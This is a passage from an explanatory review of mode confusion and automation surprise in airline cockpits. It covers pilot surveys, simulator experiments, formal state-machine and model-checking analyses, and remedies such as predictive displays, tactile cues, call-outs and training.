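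Pilots can also miss a failure while looking at the display that shows it. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, the radio signal that guides the descent failed during the approach, and its indications disappeared from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at this display. Eye-tracking data would probably have suggested that they were monitoring well. Sarter and Woods, who did not time these delays precisely, concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to tell someone about a failure.

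Johnson and Pritchett, in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would notice that an aircraft was in the wrong mode. They asked 12 airline pilots to fly approaches in a simulator using the mode that holds a chosen descent angle. During one approach, the experimenter secretly engaged vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend much too fast. Much the same confusion seems to have occurred at Strasbourg. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was significantly below its path. Because the pilots had not made the error themselves, they had no reason to doubt the mode. The experiment measured how well pilots detect such an error, but it cannot show how often they make it.

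Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, recorded the eye movements of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews to see whether they divided the monitoring between them. When the autopilot was flying, the pilot responsible for the flight path looked at the main flight instrument for an average of about 48 seconds, down from 213 without the autopilot. The monitoring pilot also looked at it less, for about 40 seconds instead of 59. Both spent more time on the navigation display. Jarvis suggests that what investigators call inadequate monitoring may sometimes be two people looking at the same things, so that both miss the same change.

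### How often does it happen?

The best estimates of how often automation surprises happen in ordinary flying come from surveying pilots. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three surprises a year. The typical pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one in the sample led to damage. They estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

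The survey counted surprises, though, not mode confusion. De Boer and Hurts asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One pilot described an aircraft that turned back towards the start of the approach after the crew had reprogrammed it. The pilot knew why this happened and was surprised only for a fraction of a second. The count includes cases like this, which involve no lasting false belief, and leaves out confusion that the crew never discovered.

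*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* addressed mode confusion more directly. The 145 pilots who answered reported an average of 2.01 (±0.40) mode confusions a year. Less experienced pilots reported more, and the confusions were concentrated in the last stages of flight. Vertical navigation modes again caused the most trouble. The two surveys produced similar numbers, but both relied on volunteers and their memory, so pilots who had forgotten most surprises would have reported too few.

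A task force of the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, examined 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997. It judged that poor interaction between the crew and the automatic flight systems was one of the causes in 20% of them. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an undated online article, says a 2013 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that surprise played a part in 23% of accidents and 45% of incidents. The article's reliability is doubtful, and it also credits a different researcher, Joris Field, with a survey of 145 pilots that has the same results as the Brazilian survey.

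Even accurate percentages of this kind would not show how often pilots are confused, because they describe only flights that had already gone wrong and that investigators chose to examine. Estimating how much confusion adds to the risk would also require knowing how many crews were confused on flights that ended safely. Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Researchers readily see coordination problems between crews and automation in simulators, the same problems occur occasionally in service and usually do no harm, and a few contribute to accidents.

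In 1996 an FAA team examined how crews interacted with modern cockpits. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, there was considerable evidence that pilots often poorly understood what the automation did. The team's co-chair, Kathy Abbott of NASA, said that most pilots reported learning to handle the automation mainly on the job, and that it took about a year of airline flying to become competent. The report cited the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, where the pilot had tried to overpower the autopilot, much as the Interflug captain had near Moscow. Woods and Sarter took part in the review, so it was not fully independent of the research described above.

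The 2013 report came from a working group of regulators and industry. It found that mode confusion errors were still occurring and could cause automation surprises, and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and hesitated to intervene. It also concluded that training had not completely eliminated the errors. Together, the two reviews are good evidence that the problem lasted at least 17 years, but neither gives a rate that could show whether it had become more or less common.

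### Does "loss of mode awareness" explain anything?

Sarter and Woods wrote that a lack of mode awareness seemed to be the underlying reason for the difficulties in their experiment. Critics have questioned whether such statements explain anything. For example, an investigator might say that a crew let the aircraft descend too fast because the crew had lost mode awareness. If the only evidence for that loss is the fast descent, the explanation is circular.

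Dekker and Hollnagel made this kind of objection in a 2004 paper, *Human factors and folk models*. According to *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017), they argued that terms such as "complacency" and "lack of situational awareness" explain nothing and end up blaming the operator. The same objection can be made to "loss of mode awareness". Saying that the Bangalore crew lost mode awareness would hide the fact that the check pilot named the correct mode 24 seconds before impact, and would not explain why this did not help.

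Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are scientific concepts supported by a large body of experiments. Their central point was that researchers can measure each concept separately from a person's performance. If so, explanations that use these concepts need not be circular. An experimenter could establish what a pilot believes about the mode, then test whether that belief predicts what the pilot does next.

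Sarter and Woods's position lies between the two. They called situation awareness just a label for various mental activities, such as directing attention and tracking several influences on a process at once. They thought further attempts to agree on a definition would not be constructive, and urged researchers to study those activities instead. They still kept the term mode awareness, which suggests they found it useful for naming a group of problems even if it did not explain them.

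De Boer and Dekker used the answers of the 200 Dutch pilots to compare two models of automation surprise. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a person who trusts the automation too much stops checking it and loses awareness of the situation. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's model, a person interprets events through an existing understanding until they fit it so poorly that the person has to reinterpret them. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if the trust model was right, pilots' trust would fall sharply after a surprise, they would detect the surprise mainly through an alarm or a colleague, and the causes would be things like excessive trust.

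The answers seemed to favour the model by Rankin and colleagues. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust in the automation had not changed, and only 9% rated their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale. In 89% of cases, the pilot noticed the problem without help from an alarm or a colleague. Only 12% named excessive trust or complacency as a cause, and 8% a lack of situation awareness.

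This evidence is weaker than it looks. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that people may remember themselves as the one who solved the problem. Pilots may also be reluctant to call themselves complacent, and may not know that they were. The most common cause pilots named was a system malfunction, in 63% of cases. De Boer and Dekker interpret this as a sign that the pilots had misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. That is plausible, but the survey did not check it, and the 63% figure supports their preferred model only if the interpretation is right. They recommend studying individual surprises to find out whether faulty mental models caused them.

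The dispute is easier to resolve for a single case than for the concept as a whole. In an abandoned take-off, "the pilot did not know that the autothrottle would push the levers forward again below 64 knots" explains the mistake, because a researcher can check the pilot's knowledge separately and predict the mistake from it. "The pilot lost mode awareness" explains little, and it covers both the 13 pilots who lacked this knowledge and the three who had it but did not use it, although the two groups would need different training.

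## Can mode confusion be found in a design before anyone uses it?

The surveys and simulator studies examined aircraft that airlines were already flying, by which point a confusing rule is hard to change. Test pilots can try a new design earlier, in a simulator, but they have time for only a small fraction of the combinations of modes and actions possible in service. From the 1990s, researchers in computer science and human factors therefore developed ways to check a design on paper or by computer. They wrote down exactly how the system changes mode and what its user would expect it to do, then looked for places where the two differed.

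### Writing modes as a state machine

A state machine describes a system as a set of states, a set of events, and rules, called transitions, for how an event moves the system from one state to another. Modes are states in this sense. Some events are user actions, such as pressing a button. Others happen without the user, as when an aircraft reaches a certain altitude, and a mode change caused by one of these is uncommanded.

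Andre and Degani described a car's cruise control in this way after it caused Degani to lose control of his car. On a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour, he switched on the cruise control and set the speed. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was on. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal, planning to coast down the ramp and turn slowly at the end. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and the car sped into an intersection, which happened to be empty.

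The cruise control has five states. It can be off, or on with no speed set. It is active when it is controlling the speed, and overridden while the driver presses the gas pedal to go faster. After the driver brakes, it is on standby with the set speed still stored.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The driver switches the cruise control on | On |
| On | The driver presses "set speed" at 40 | Active |
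| Active | The driver presses the gas pedal | Overridden |
| Active or overridden | The driver presses the brake | Standby |
| Standby | The driver presses "resume" | Active |
| On | The driver releases the gas pedal and the car slows to 40 | On; the car keeps slowing |
| Overridden | The driver releases the gas pedal and the car slows to 40 | Active; the cruise control holds 40 |

The last two rows have the same event but different results. Degani's car was in the overridden state, but he behaved as though it were in the "on" state. The last row also has the only automatic transition. Every other change happens as soon as the driver presses or switches something, so the driver has a reason to expect it.

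Even a driver who had memorized this table could not have predicted what the car would do, because the switches were in the same position in both states and no indicator showed that the cruise control was engaged. The driver would have had to remember which state the car was in, and Andre and Degani hold that a well-designed device should not require that. A light showing that the cruise control was engaged would have distinguished the two states. Displaying the set speed as well would have let the driver anticipate when the cruise control would take over.

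The driver does not need to tell every state apart, so what a display has to show depends on the task. On an exit ramp, the car keeps slowing in both "on" and "standby", so the difference matters only to a driver who wants to press "resume", which needs a stored speed.

### Running the machine and the user's model together

Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann developed this reasoning into a general test. The analyst first describes the machine as a state machine and decides which states the user must tell apart to do the task. The analyst then describes the user's model as another state machine, usually a simpler one, based on the manual, the training and the display. Both start from the same point and receive the same events, and after each event the analyst checks whether the state in the user's model still matches the machine's state.

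Suppose a driver's manual explains that pressing the gas pedal gives control back to the driver, but does not mention that the cruise control can take over again. The user's model then needs only two states, "I control the speed" and "the cruise control does". When the driver sets the speed, the cruise control becomes active and the model changes to "the cruise control does", so the two agree. When the driver presses the gas pedal, the cruise control becomes overridden and the model changes to "I control the speed", so they still agree. When the driver releases the pedal and the car slows to 40, the cruise control becomes active again, but the model has no rule for this event and stays at "I control the speed".

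When the user's model has the system in one mode while the machine is in another, Degani and Heymann call the mismatch an error state. The comparison can also reveal a change that the machine makes but the user's model lacks, as when MD-80 pilots unexpectedly lost their selected altitude. Or the user's model may include a change that the machine will not make. For example, six pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment believed that pressing the approach button again would cancel the approach mode. In both cases, an error state follows if the event occurs and the user relies on the faulty rule.

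The remedy depends on why the models differ. The driver in the invented example does not know a rule, so a better manual would help. Degani had forgotten the state and could not see it, so he needed a better display.

### The altitude capture that "didn't arm"

One person can check every combination in a cruise control by hand, but an autopilot has too many. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, used a computer to check them instead. In model checking, a program starts from a system's initial state and tries the possible events in every order until it has visited every reachable state or found one that breaks a given rule. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led there.

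Rushby tested the method on an altitude error that Everett Palmer of NASA had described in a 1995 paper, "Oops, it didn't arm". The error occurred in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and it was one of five cases in which an aircraft missed its altitude.

The crew were at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the selected altitude. He set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet he pressed a button that made the autopilot hold airspeed instead of climb rate. Altitude capture stayed armed.

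Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically entered a levelling-off mode, which guides the aircraft smoothly onto its altitude. This disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode. Altitude capture stayed disarmed, so nothing was left to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

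The captain's explanation was wrong because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only lasting sign was that the label for the armed mode had disappeared from the display. Earlier in the climb, turning the same wheel would have changed only how fast the aircraft climbed.

Rushby described the autopilot with just two variables, its current mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling-off or altitude hold) and whether altitude capture was armed. He left out the altitude itself and kept only two events, the aircraft coming near the selected altitude and reaching it.

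For the pilot's model he used a single variable, whether the aircraft was going to stop at the selected altitude. The pilot's model switches this on when the pilot arms altitude capture, and off when the pilot disarms it or the aircraft arrives. It contains nothing about the levelling-off mode, since a pilot could reasonably regard that as a detail of how the autopilot does its job. The two descriptions agree if the following rule holds in every reachable state:

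*the pilot expects the aircraft to stop* if and only if *altitude capture is armed* or *the autopilot is in levelling-off mode*

The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer, with much the same sequence as in the simulator.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Altitude capture armed? | Pilot expects the aircraft to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
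| The pilot arms altitude capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft comes near the altitude | Levelling-off | No | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

Rushby's description leaves out so much detail that it permits some impossible sequences, such as reaching the altitude before coming near it. But it also includes everything the aircraft can do, so if the search finds no violation in the description, the aircraft has none either. The search may report errors that could never happen, and the analyst then has to add detail to rule them out.

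The method was also useful for checking repairs. Palmer and the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson had analysed the same case by hand and suggested keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. Rushby made this change and ran the search again. The change removed the original problem but created another. If the pilot selected altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot cancelled altitude capture, but in the pilot's model the aircraft would still stop at the selected altitude later. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but they had not reported this conflict.

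Rushby then let altitude hold suspend altitude capture instead of cancelling it. The next search showed that a pilot who pressed the arming button again while the aircraft was levelling off would expect the capture to be cancelled, but the aircraft would level off anyway. He changed the design so that the autopilot ignored the button during levelling-off. Only seven of the 16 combinations of the three variables could then occur, and the search found no disagreement between the two descriptions in any of them.

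This last result is weaker than the others, because a pilot who presses a button and gets no response may also be confused. The search could not detect this confusion because Rushby had built the same exception into the pilot's model, which assumes the pilot knows the button does nothing at that point. He also did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, and offered it as a demonstration of the method.

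Rushby used the same program to simulate a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any time. The search found many errors. He then added a light that was on whenever altitude capture was armed, and had the simulated pilot check it before every action. With these changes, the pilot's expectation was correct after each of the pilot's own actions. The design was therefore safe for a forgetful pilot who always checks the light, but crews in eye-tracking studies relied little on the mode annunciations.

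### Searching for features that invite errors

An analyst can also look for features that have caused trouble in other systems. Leveson and colleagues listed such features in 1997, partly from Sarter and Woods's findings. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, gives the list's six categories and applies them to an invented flight management system based on the MD-11's pilot guide. In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) worked out how to search for most of the categories by computer.

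| Feature | Meaning | A way to search for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same entry or display means different things in different modes | Check whether the effect of each input depends on the system's state |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar situations require different actions | Compare the user's steps in similar tasks |
| Uncommanded mode changes | The mode changes without a direct request | List everything that can change the mode apart from the user's actions |
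| Lack of feedback | The display does not show the current state or a coming change | Try to prove that different combinations of modes always produce different displays |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The system restricts or ignores a command | Try to prove that every input causes a visible change |
| Unintended side effects | An action does more than the user meant | Write down the intended effect of each input and try to prove that nothing else changes |

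Rodriguez and colleagues found that their invented system makes a change the pilot did not command and gives poor feedback about it. If the aircraft goes too fast while descending along its calculated path, the system levels it off until it slows down. The pilot sees a message that the aircraft has exceeded the speed limit, but the mode annunciation stays the same. They suggested adding alerts when the descent stops and restarts, which would make the change easier to notice but would not prevent it.

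The same system had two messages that looked like a pair but required different responses. "Add drag" meant the aircraft was too fast and the pilot had to use the speed brakes. "Reduce drag" meant it was too slow, but the pilot did not need to do anything, because the system would add thrust if the speed fell further. A pilot who had learned to act on "Add drag" could reasonably think that "Reduce drag" also called for action.

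Joshi and colleagues analysed a specification of a flight guidance system, which calculates steering commands for the autopilot and the flight director. Most of their searches started from a statement they expected to be false, such as "nothing can put the system into this mode". The software then produced a case in which the statement failed. They added that case to the statement as an exception and ran the software again, repeating this until it could prove that there were no other exceptions.

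They applied this to roll mode, a default that takes over when another mode ends and that pilots never select directly. People who knew the specification well had listed 19 ways to enter roll mode, and the analysis found two more. None of the 21 was surprising once the researchers had seen it, but nobody had produced the full list unaided.

Pressing the flight director switch turns the mode annunciations on if they are off. If they are on, pressing the switch may turn them off or leave them on, depending on four other conditions. One is whether the other pilot's flight director is on, which a pilot can see only by looking across at that pilot's display. Joshi and colleagues call this a hidden mode, a state that changes how the system responds but does not appear on the pilot's own display.

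They thought this dependence was probably not a significant source of confusion. At Bangalore, however, a similar dependence between the two flight director switches kept the engines at idle. An analyst who finds a dependence like this still has to work out what else it affects.

### What the analysis cannot settle

Someone has to supply the user's model, because it can't be observed directly. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which an aircraft's automation did something unexpected. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. If an analyst assumed that pilots knew the right rule for the hardest event, comparing that model with the system would show no mismatch, even though about four in five pilots could not fully explain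 the event.

Rushby answers that the method is meant to find error-prone designs, not to describe any particular pilot's mind. If a design contradicts a simple model that a reasonable pilot might form from the training material, it deserves attention whether or not most pilots hold that model. This argument is convincing when the search finds a problem, but a search that finds none shows only that the design agrees with the assumed model, and pilots may hold a different one.

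An analyst can partly avoid the difficulty by asking how much a user would need to know to operate the system safely. According to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), Crow and colleagues proposed building a model from questionnaires and refining it into the smallest safe one. Rushby suggests using the size of such a model to judge the design. If even the simplest adequate model has many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. This method identifies what pilots ought to know, but researchers still have to find out whether they know it. The 2023 survey describes extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as a continuing challenge.

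A state machine also leaves out most of what happens in a person's mind. In a simple model of the user, a rule is either present or absent, so the model cannot represent inert knowledge, as when the three pilots remembered the autothrottle only after researchers asked about it. Rushby acknowledges that his approach does not cover failures to recall the right model or excessive demands on a pilot's attention.

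Proving that a display is adequate does not mean that pilots will notice what it shows. Joshi and colleagues proved that any two different combinations of modes in their system would produce different displays. But Rosenkrans (2008), in the magazine article *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a 2004 report by Boeing researchers that pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes even though a green box briefly highlighted each one.

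Analysis can also find a mismatch that never occurs in use. An exhaustive search treats a one-in-a-million sequence the same as one that happens every day. Joshi and colleagues therefore wanted engineers, pilots and human factors experts to review the results, and Rodriguez and colleagues left it to human factors experts to decide what to do about a hazardous mode change.

Those experts could easily underestimate a problem. The design in Palmer's case was vulnerable the whole time the aircraft was levelling off, but the error could seem like a freak coincidence because the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed. Rodriguez and colleagues note that pilots had sent many reports of this error to NASA's confidential incident reporting system. Incident reports can help identify which of the mismatches matter.

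The 2023 survey describes more recent formal work, including the use of a design tool called ADEPT to compare an interface with a mental model. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) instead adapts a hazard analysis method that Leveson, a co-author, had developed. The analyst begins with the commands that people and automated controllers can give, and asks how each command, or its absence, could lead to a loss. This suits systems whose rules nobody has written out as a complete state machine, a limitation that also matters for AI agents, but its search is not exhaustive.

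Rosenkrans reports that the NASA and Rockwell Collins programme that included Joshi and colleagues' work examined a flight guidance system in two ways. The team connected a software model of the system to a desktop cockpit simulation so that designers, pilots and human factors specialists could try it, then searched the model's logic by computer. Neither Rushby, Rodriguez and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues tested whether pilots make fewer errors with a design repaired in this way.

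## Which displays, procedures and training reduce mode confusion?

Analyzing a design can show where pilots are likely to misread it, but the right fix depends on why they misread it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro identifies two main causes, a poor mental model and poor information about the automation's state, and argues that no single remedy can fix both.

*Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) summarises an analysis of 184 automation surprises that crews reported to NASA between 1990 and 1994. Data entry mistakes contributed to 46% of them, failure to detect or anticipate a mode change to 20%, and insufficient knowledge of the equipment to 18%. About 30% of the reports fell into more than one category. Better mode displays would probably have helped in only some of these cases.

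### Fewer modes and simpler rules

Designers can keep pilots from confusing two modes by merging them. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical flight, according to the 2004 report by Boeing researchers that Rosenkrans quotes. Boeing worked on a new design with seven modes for everything from taxiing to landing. Its indications described what the aircraft was doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so pilots would not have to memorise the rules behind each label.

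In Aviation Today, Riley described Boeing's plans for the autopilot panel. Pilots would choose a descent by its purpose, such as "normal", "passenger comfort" or "emergency". Every control would have one function, which should prevent errors like the one at Strasbourg, where two kinds of target shared a display.

Riley's team at Honeywell tried to remove modes altogether. Their pilots entered commands in the form that air traffic controllers use, such as an instruction to cross a named point above a certain altitude. Ten pilots planned a route and then changed it several times, using both this system and a modern graphical planning tool. They needed about half as long with the command language, which took about 15 minutes to learn. The test measured speed and ease of use, but not whether the pilots could better predict the aircraft's behaviour.

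Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, reviewed earlier redesigns and concluded that a handful had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Yet the cockpits of the newest airliners had changed little, which he attributes to cost. Pilots can fly the old and new versions of an aircraft under a common type rating (the qualification for a particular aircraft type) if the cockpits are much the same. A different interface could end the shared rating, and it would also add training costs and the risk of certification problems.

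Another objection to removing modes is that every mode is useful to somebody. Woods and Sarter point out that airlines disagree about which modes are basic, so manufacturers can't easily decide which to drop. An airline can forbid its pilots to use a mode, but the automation may still enter it by itself, so Woods and Sarter give high priority to the rules for uncommanded mode changes. A manufacturer can simplify those rules without removing anything a pilot would deliberately select, but it would still have to check the result, because Rushby found that a repair can create a new mismatch.

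### Clearer mode annunciations

Feary and colleagues tested an annunciator that described the aircraft's behaviour instead of naming the control mode. They also wrote a training programme on the logic of vertical guidance, based on what the software actually did.

Three groups of airline pilots flew a complete flight in an MD-11 simulator. One group had the training, another had the training and the new annunciator, and the third had neither. The pilots with training alone performed better than those with neither, and the pilots with both did better still. This is good evidence for the combination. But no group used the new annunciator without the training, so the experiment cannot show whether it would help pilots who had not learned the logic behind it.

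Woods and Sarter doubt that small changes to the existing annunciations would help much. They want displays that draw attention to changes, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining separate items. Their model is the moving map, which shows the aircraft's position and route ahead in one picture. Hutchins took a similar graphical approach in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, using icons for the modes, and a prototype was installed in a NASA simulator.

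### What US and European rules require

In 2006 the FAA amended section 25.1329, its rule on flight guidance systems, for the first time since 1964. Rosenkrans reports that the FAA and the European Aviation Safety Agency harmonised their versions. The rule requires an aircraft to indicate the current mode, any armed modes and any mode changes the system makes by itself, and the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. A broader rule, numbered 25.1302 in both the FAA and European codes, requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where its behaviour matters to the crew's work.

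The FAA's guidance on section 25.1329 recommends that the display briefly attract attention when an armed mode becomes active, for example by boxing and flashing the label for ten seconds. If the system is holding the aircraft away from an unsafe speed for some time, the annunciation should make this clear. A sound may also be necessary when the autopilot is working hard to compensate for something, such as ice on the wings, or is near the limit of what it can correct, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects.

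Manufacturers also have to consider known sources of error in the controls, including speed and heading knobs that feel alike and switches that respond to a very light touch. In a 2007 report to NASA, a DC-9 captain said his first officer had knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. The aircraft climbed about 300 feet before the crew corrected it.

The guidance on flashing labels may not be enough, because pilots in Boeing's research missed many highlighted mode changes. A label that flashes for ten seconds should be easier to notice than a brief highlight, but the pilot still has to be looking in roughly the right place. These are also rules for approving new designs, so airlines can keep using cockpits they bought decades ago without these improvements.

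### Displays of what the automation will do next

Many automation surprises involve climbs and descents, which the usual map from above cannot show. A vertical situation display adds a side view of the planned climb or descent. *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes tests of an early version with airline pilots in situations known to cause mode awareness problems. The display made a significant difference in some types of situation but not others. Boeing began to offer a side view on the 737 in 2003, and it is now an option on several other airliners.

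The side view shows the planned path and the aircraft's present angle of flight, which can mislead a pilot while the speed is changing. Suppose the flight management system has planned a descent at 290 knots, slowing to 250 just before a point that the aircraft must cross at 11,000 feet. A controller then asks the crew to slow down early. The aircraft descends less steeply while it slows, so it rises above the planned path, and the display makes it look as if it will cross the point too high. But once it has reached 250 knots, the aircraft will descend more steeply than it would have at 290, and it will cross the point at 11,000 feet without speed brakes. Pilots who see only the present angle almost always extend the brakes, which wastes fuel.

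Etherington, Kramer and colleagues tested a system that predicts the aircraft's path for the next five minutes from the automation's actual settings and the conditions outside (*Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*). The display shows the planned route as a magenta line and the predicted path as a green one. A green circle labeled with the new mode marks each place where the mode will change. In the altitude capture error that Palmer described, the green line would probably have run straight through 5,000 feet as soon as the captain turned the wheel.

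Ten crews from three US airlines flew arrivals into New York in a NASA simulator. The pilots rated the acceptability of the prediction just below the top of a seven-point scale. They rated their workload no higher than with displays like those of a Boeing 787, which partly answers the objection that another display gives pilots more to do. The researchers did not measure whether the crews made fewer mode errors, and they used flight data only to compare fuel consumption during one part of the arrival. The pilots had also seen the same arrival and speed instruction in training, so the test did not measure how well the display works in situations a crew has not practised.

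Since manufacturers were unlikely to replace the cockpit interface, Mumaw proposed a cheaper way to reach the same goal, which was to add an "interpreter" display to existing aircraft. It would show in a simple graphic what the automation was doing and would do next. He described its evaluation as initial. *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) compared a display called "Automation Does What?" with a cockpit like the 787's. Mumaw was a member of the team, and the display appears to be a version of his. The team collected pilots' comments, eye movements and flight data. The project shows that researchers can fit such a display into a realistic cockpit, but not yet that it prevents confusion.

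A prediction also needs to cover expected changes that will not happen. Barshi (2024) argues in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that automation should indicate when the conditions for a coming change are not met. If the Korean Air Lines crew did arm the navigation mode in 1983, a warning might have alerted them that the aircraft was too far from its track for the mode to become active.

Woods and Sarter warn against adding a display for every problem that comes to light, because each new display competes with the others for attention and the extra data makes it harder for the crew to find what matters. They recommend designing for a group of related problems together and testing the result alongside everything else that might be happening in the cockpit.

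### Signals that pilots can feel

Pilots often miss an annunciation because their eyes are elsewhere, so some researchers have tried signalling the mode through other senses. In text-editing experiments by Sellen and colleagues, some participants changed mode with a key and others with a foot pedal, with or without a visual sign of the mode. Both the visual sign and the pedal reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more and also made changing mode less mentally demanding. A second experiment examined whether the pedal's advantage came from having to hold it down, which gives a constant reminder of the mode and ends the mode when the foot comes up.

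Pilots could not hold down a pedal for each mode on a long flight, and the autopilot would still have to change mode by itself. But the automation can send a signal that the pilot feels. *Good vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) compared a visual cue, a vibration, and both together as ways to indicate unexpected changes in an automated cockpit system during a simulation.

In *Good vibrations*, participants detected more uncommanded mode changes and responded faster in both conditions with vibration than with the visual cue alone. The vibration did not interfere with the visual tasks they were doing at the same time, and those tasks did not make the vibration less effective. These results fit the theory that people can handle two streams of information more easily when each uses a different sense. Nikolic and Sarter also had promising results with cues in peripheral vision, which people can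 notice without looking directly at them.

Most mode changes are routine, so a pilot who feels a vibration at every one may find it a nuisance and learn to ignore it. Woods and Sarter similarly argue that a sound played whenever the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's balance would give the crew too much information. The automation could signal only changes the pilot did not command, but even these are usually harmless.

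A cue that carries some information about what has happened may work better. Hameed, Ferris and colleagues, in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, gave 30 participants a continuous task and used such cues to help them decide whether to switch to another. The experiment concerned interruptions, so it supports the principle but doesn't show that pilots could tell modes apart by touch. A vibration also can't make up for missing knowledge, which seems to have been the problem at Bangalore.

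### Call-outs and switching the automation off

Many airlines rely on procedures, which cost less than a new display. In a call-out, a pilot reads a mode change aloud. This makes the pilot look at the annunciation and informs the other pilot, who may not have made or seen the change. The Flight Safety Foundation's guidance on approach and landing accidents recommends calling out all mode changes, and the Air Transport Association of America has advised pilots to scan the annunciations deliberately, not just after selecting a mode.

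Woods and Sarter say that just telling pilots to look at the annunciations or call out changes is generally ineffective in a changing environment. Pilots cannot call out a change they haven't noticed, and crews monitor least closely when they do not expect one. Pilots who call out every routine change may also end up only reciting labels. At Bangalore, the check pilot in effect made an accurate call-out, but it did not lead either pilot to add power.

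Call-outs are meant to share information between two pilots, and they can do that even if they rarely catch an unexpected mode change. They would probably be more useful if the pilot said what the mode would do, such as level off at 5,000 feet, so that the other pilot could object if the altitude was wrong. Neither the recommendations to use call-outs nor Woods and Sarter's criticism of them is backed by a measured effect, so their value remains largely a matter of judgement.

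Another procedure is to switch the automation off when it does something unexpected. In an A320 simulator study that Riley describes, 18 pilots had to abandon a landing from below 100 feet, where the automatic thrust control disengages and the usual lever position gives full thrust. Only one pilot stayed within the speed limit for the extended wing flaps, and he did so by disconnecting all the automation. Five others let the aircraft reach its maximum operating speed close to the ground.

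That pilot's success is a single case, and disconnecting is not always simple, as the Interflug and Bangalore crews found. Woods and Sarter add that an all-or-nothing handover leaves the pilot to take over a worsening situation without the automation's help, so they want pilots to have intermediate ways to redirect the automation. Disconnecting is still valuable if pilots practise doing it early enough in a problem and know exactly which action disconnects which system.

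### Teaching how the automation works

Airlines often teach automation through recipes, fixed sequences of steps for common tasks. Recipes stop working when a controller changes the clearance or the aircraft is in an unusual state. Training by exploration would let pilots try combinations of modes in a simulator and see the consequences, including those that recipes avoid. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that crews needed more chances to explore the system, and that they had to rely on recipes more than anyone liked.

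Inert knowledge is a good reason to train pilots through exploration. Another lecture would not have helped the three pilots who remembered the autothrottle only when asked, because they needed to practise recognising when the rule applies. Feary and colleagues' experiment shows that teaching the logic of the automation helps, but it did not compare exploration with recipes, so it does not show which way of teaching that logic works best.

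Bender (2025) calls for practice with automation in a simulator or in flight, dedicated lessons on how it works, and more consistent teaching. These are sensible requests, but training time is limited, and no pilot could explore all of the MD-11's rules for changing between vertical modes. Woods and Sarter found that airlines under economic pressure tend to use better training methods to shorten courses rather than to train pilots to a higher standard.

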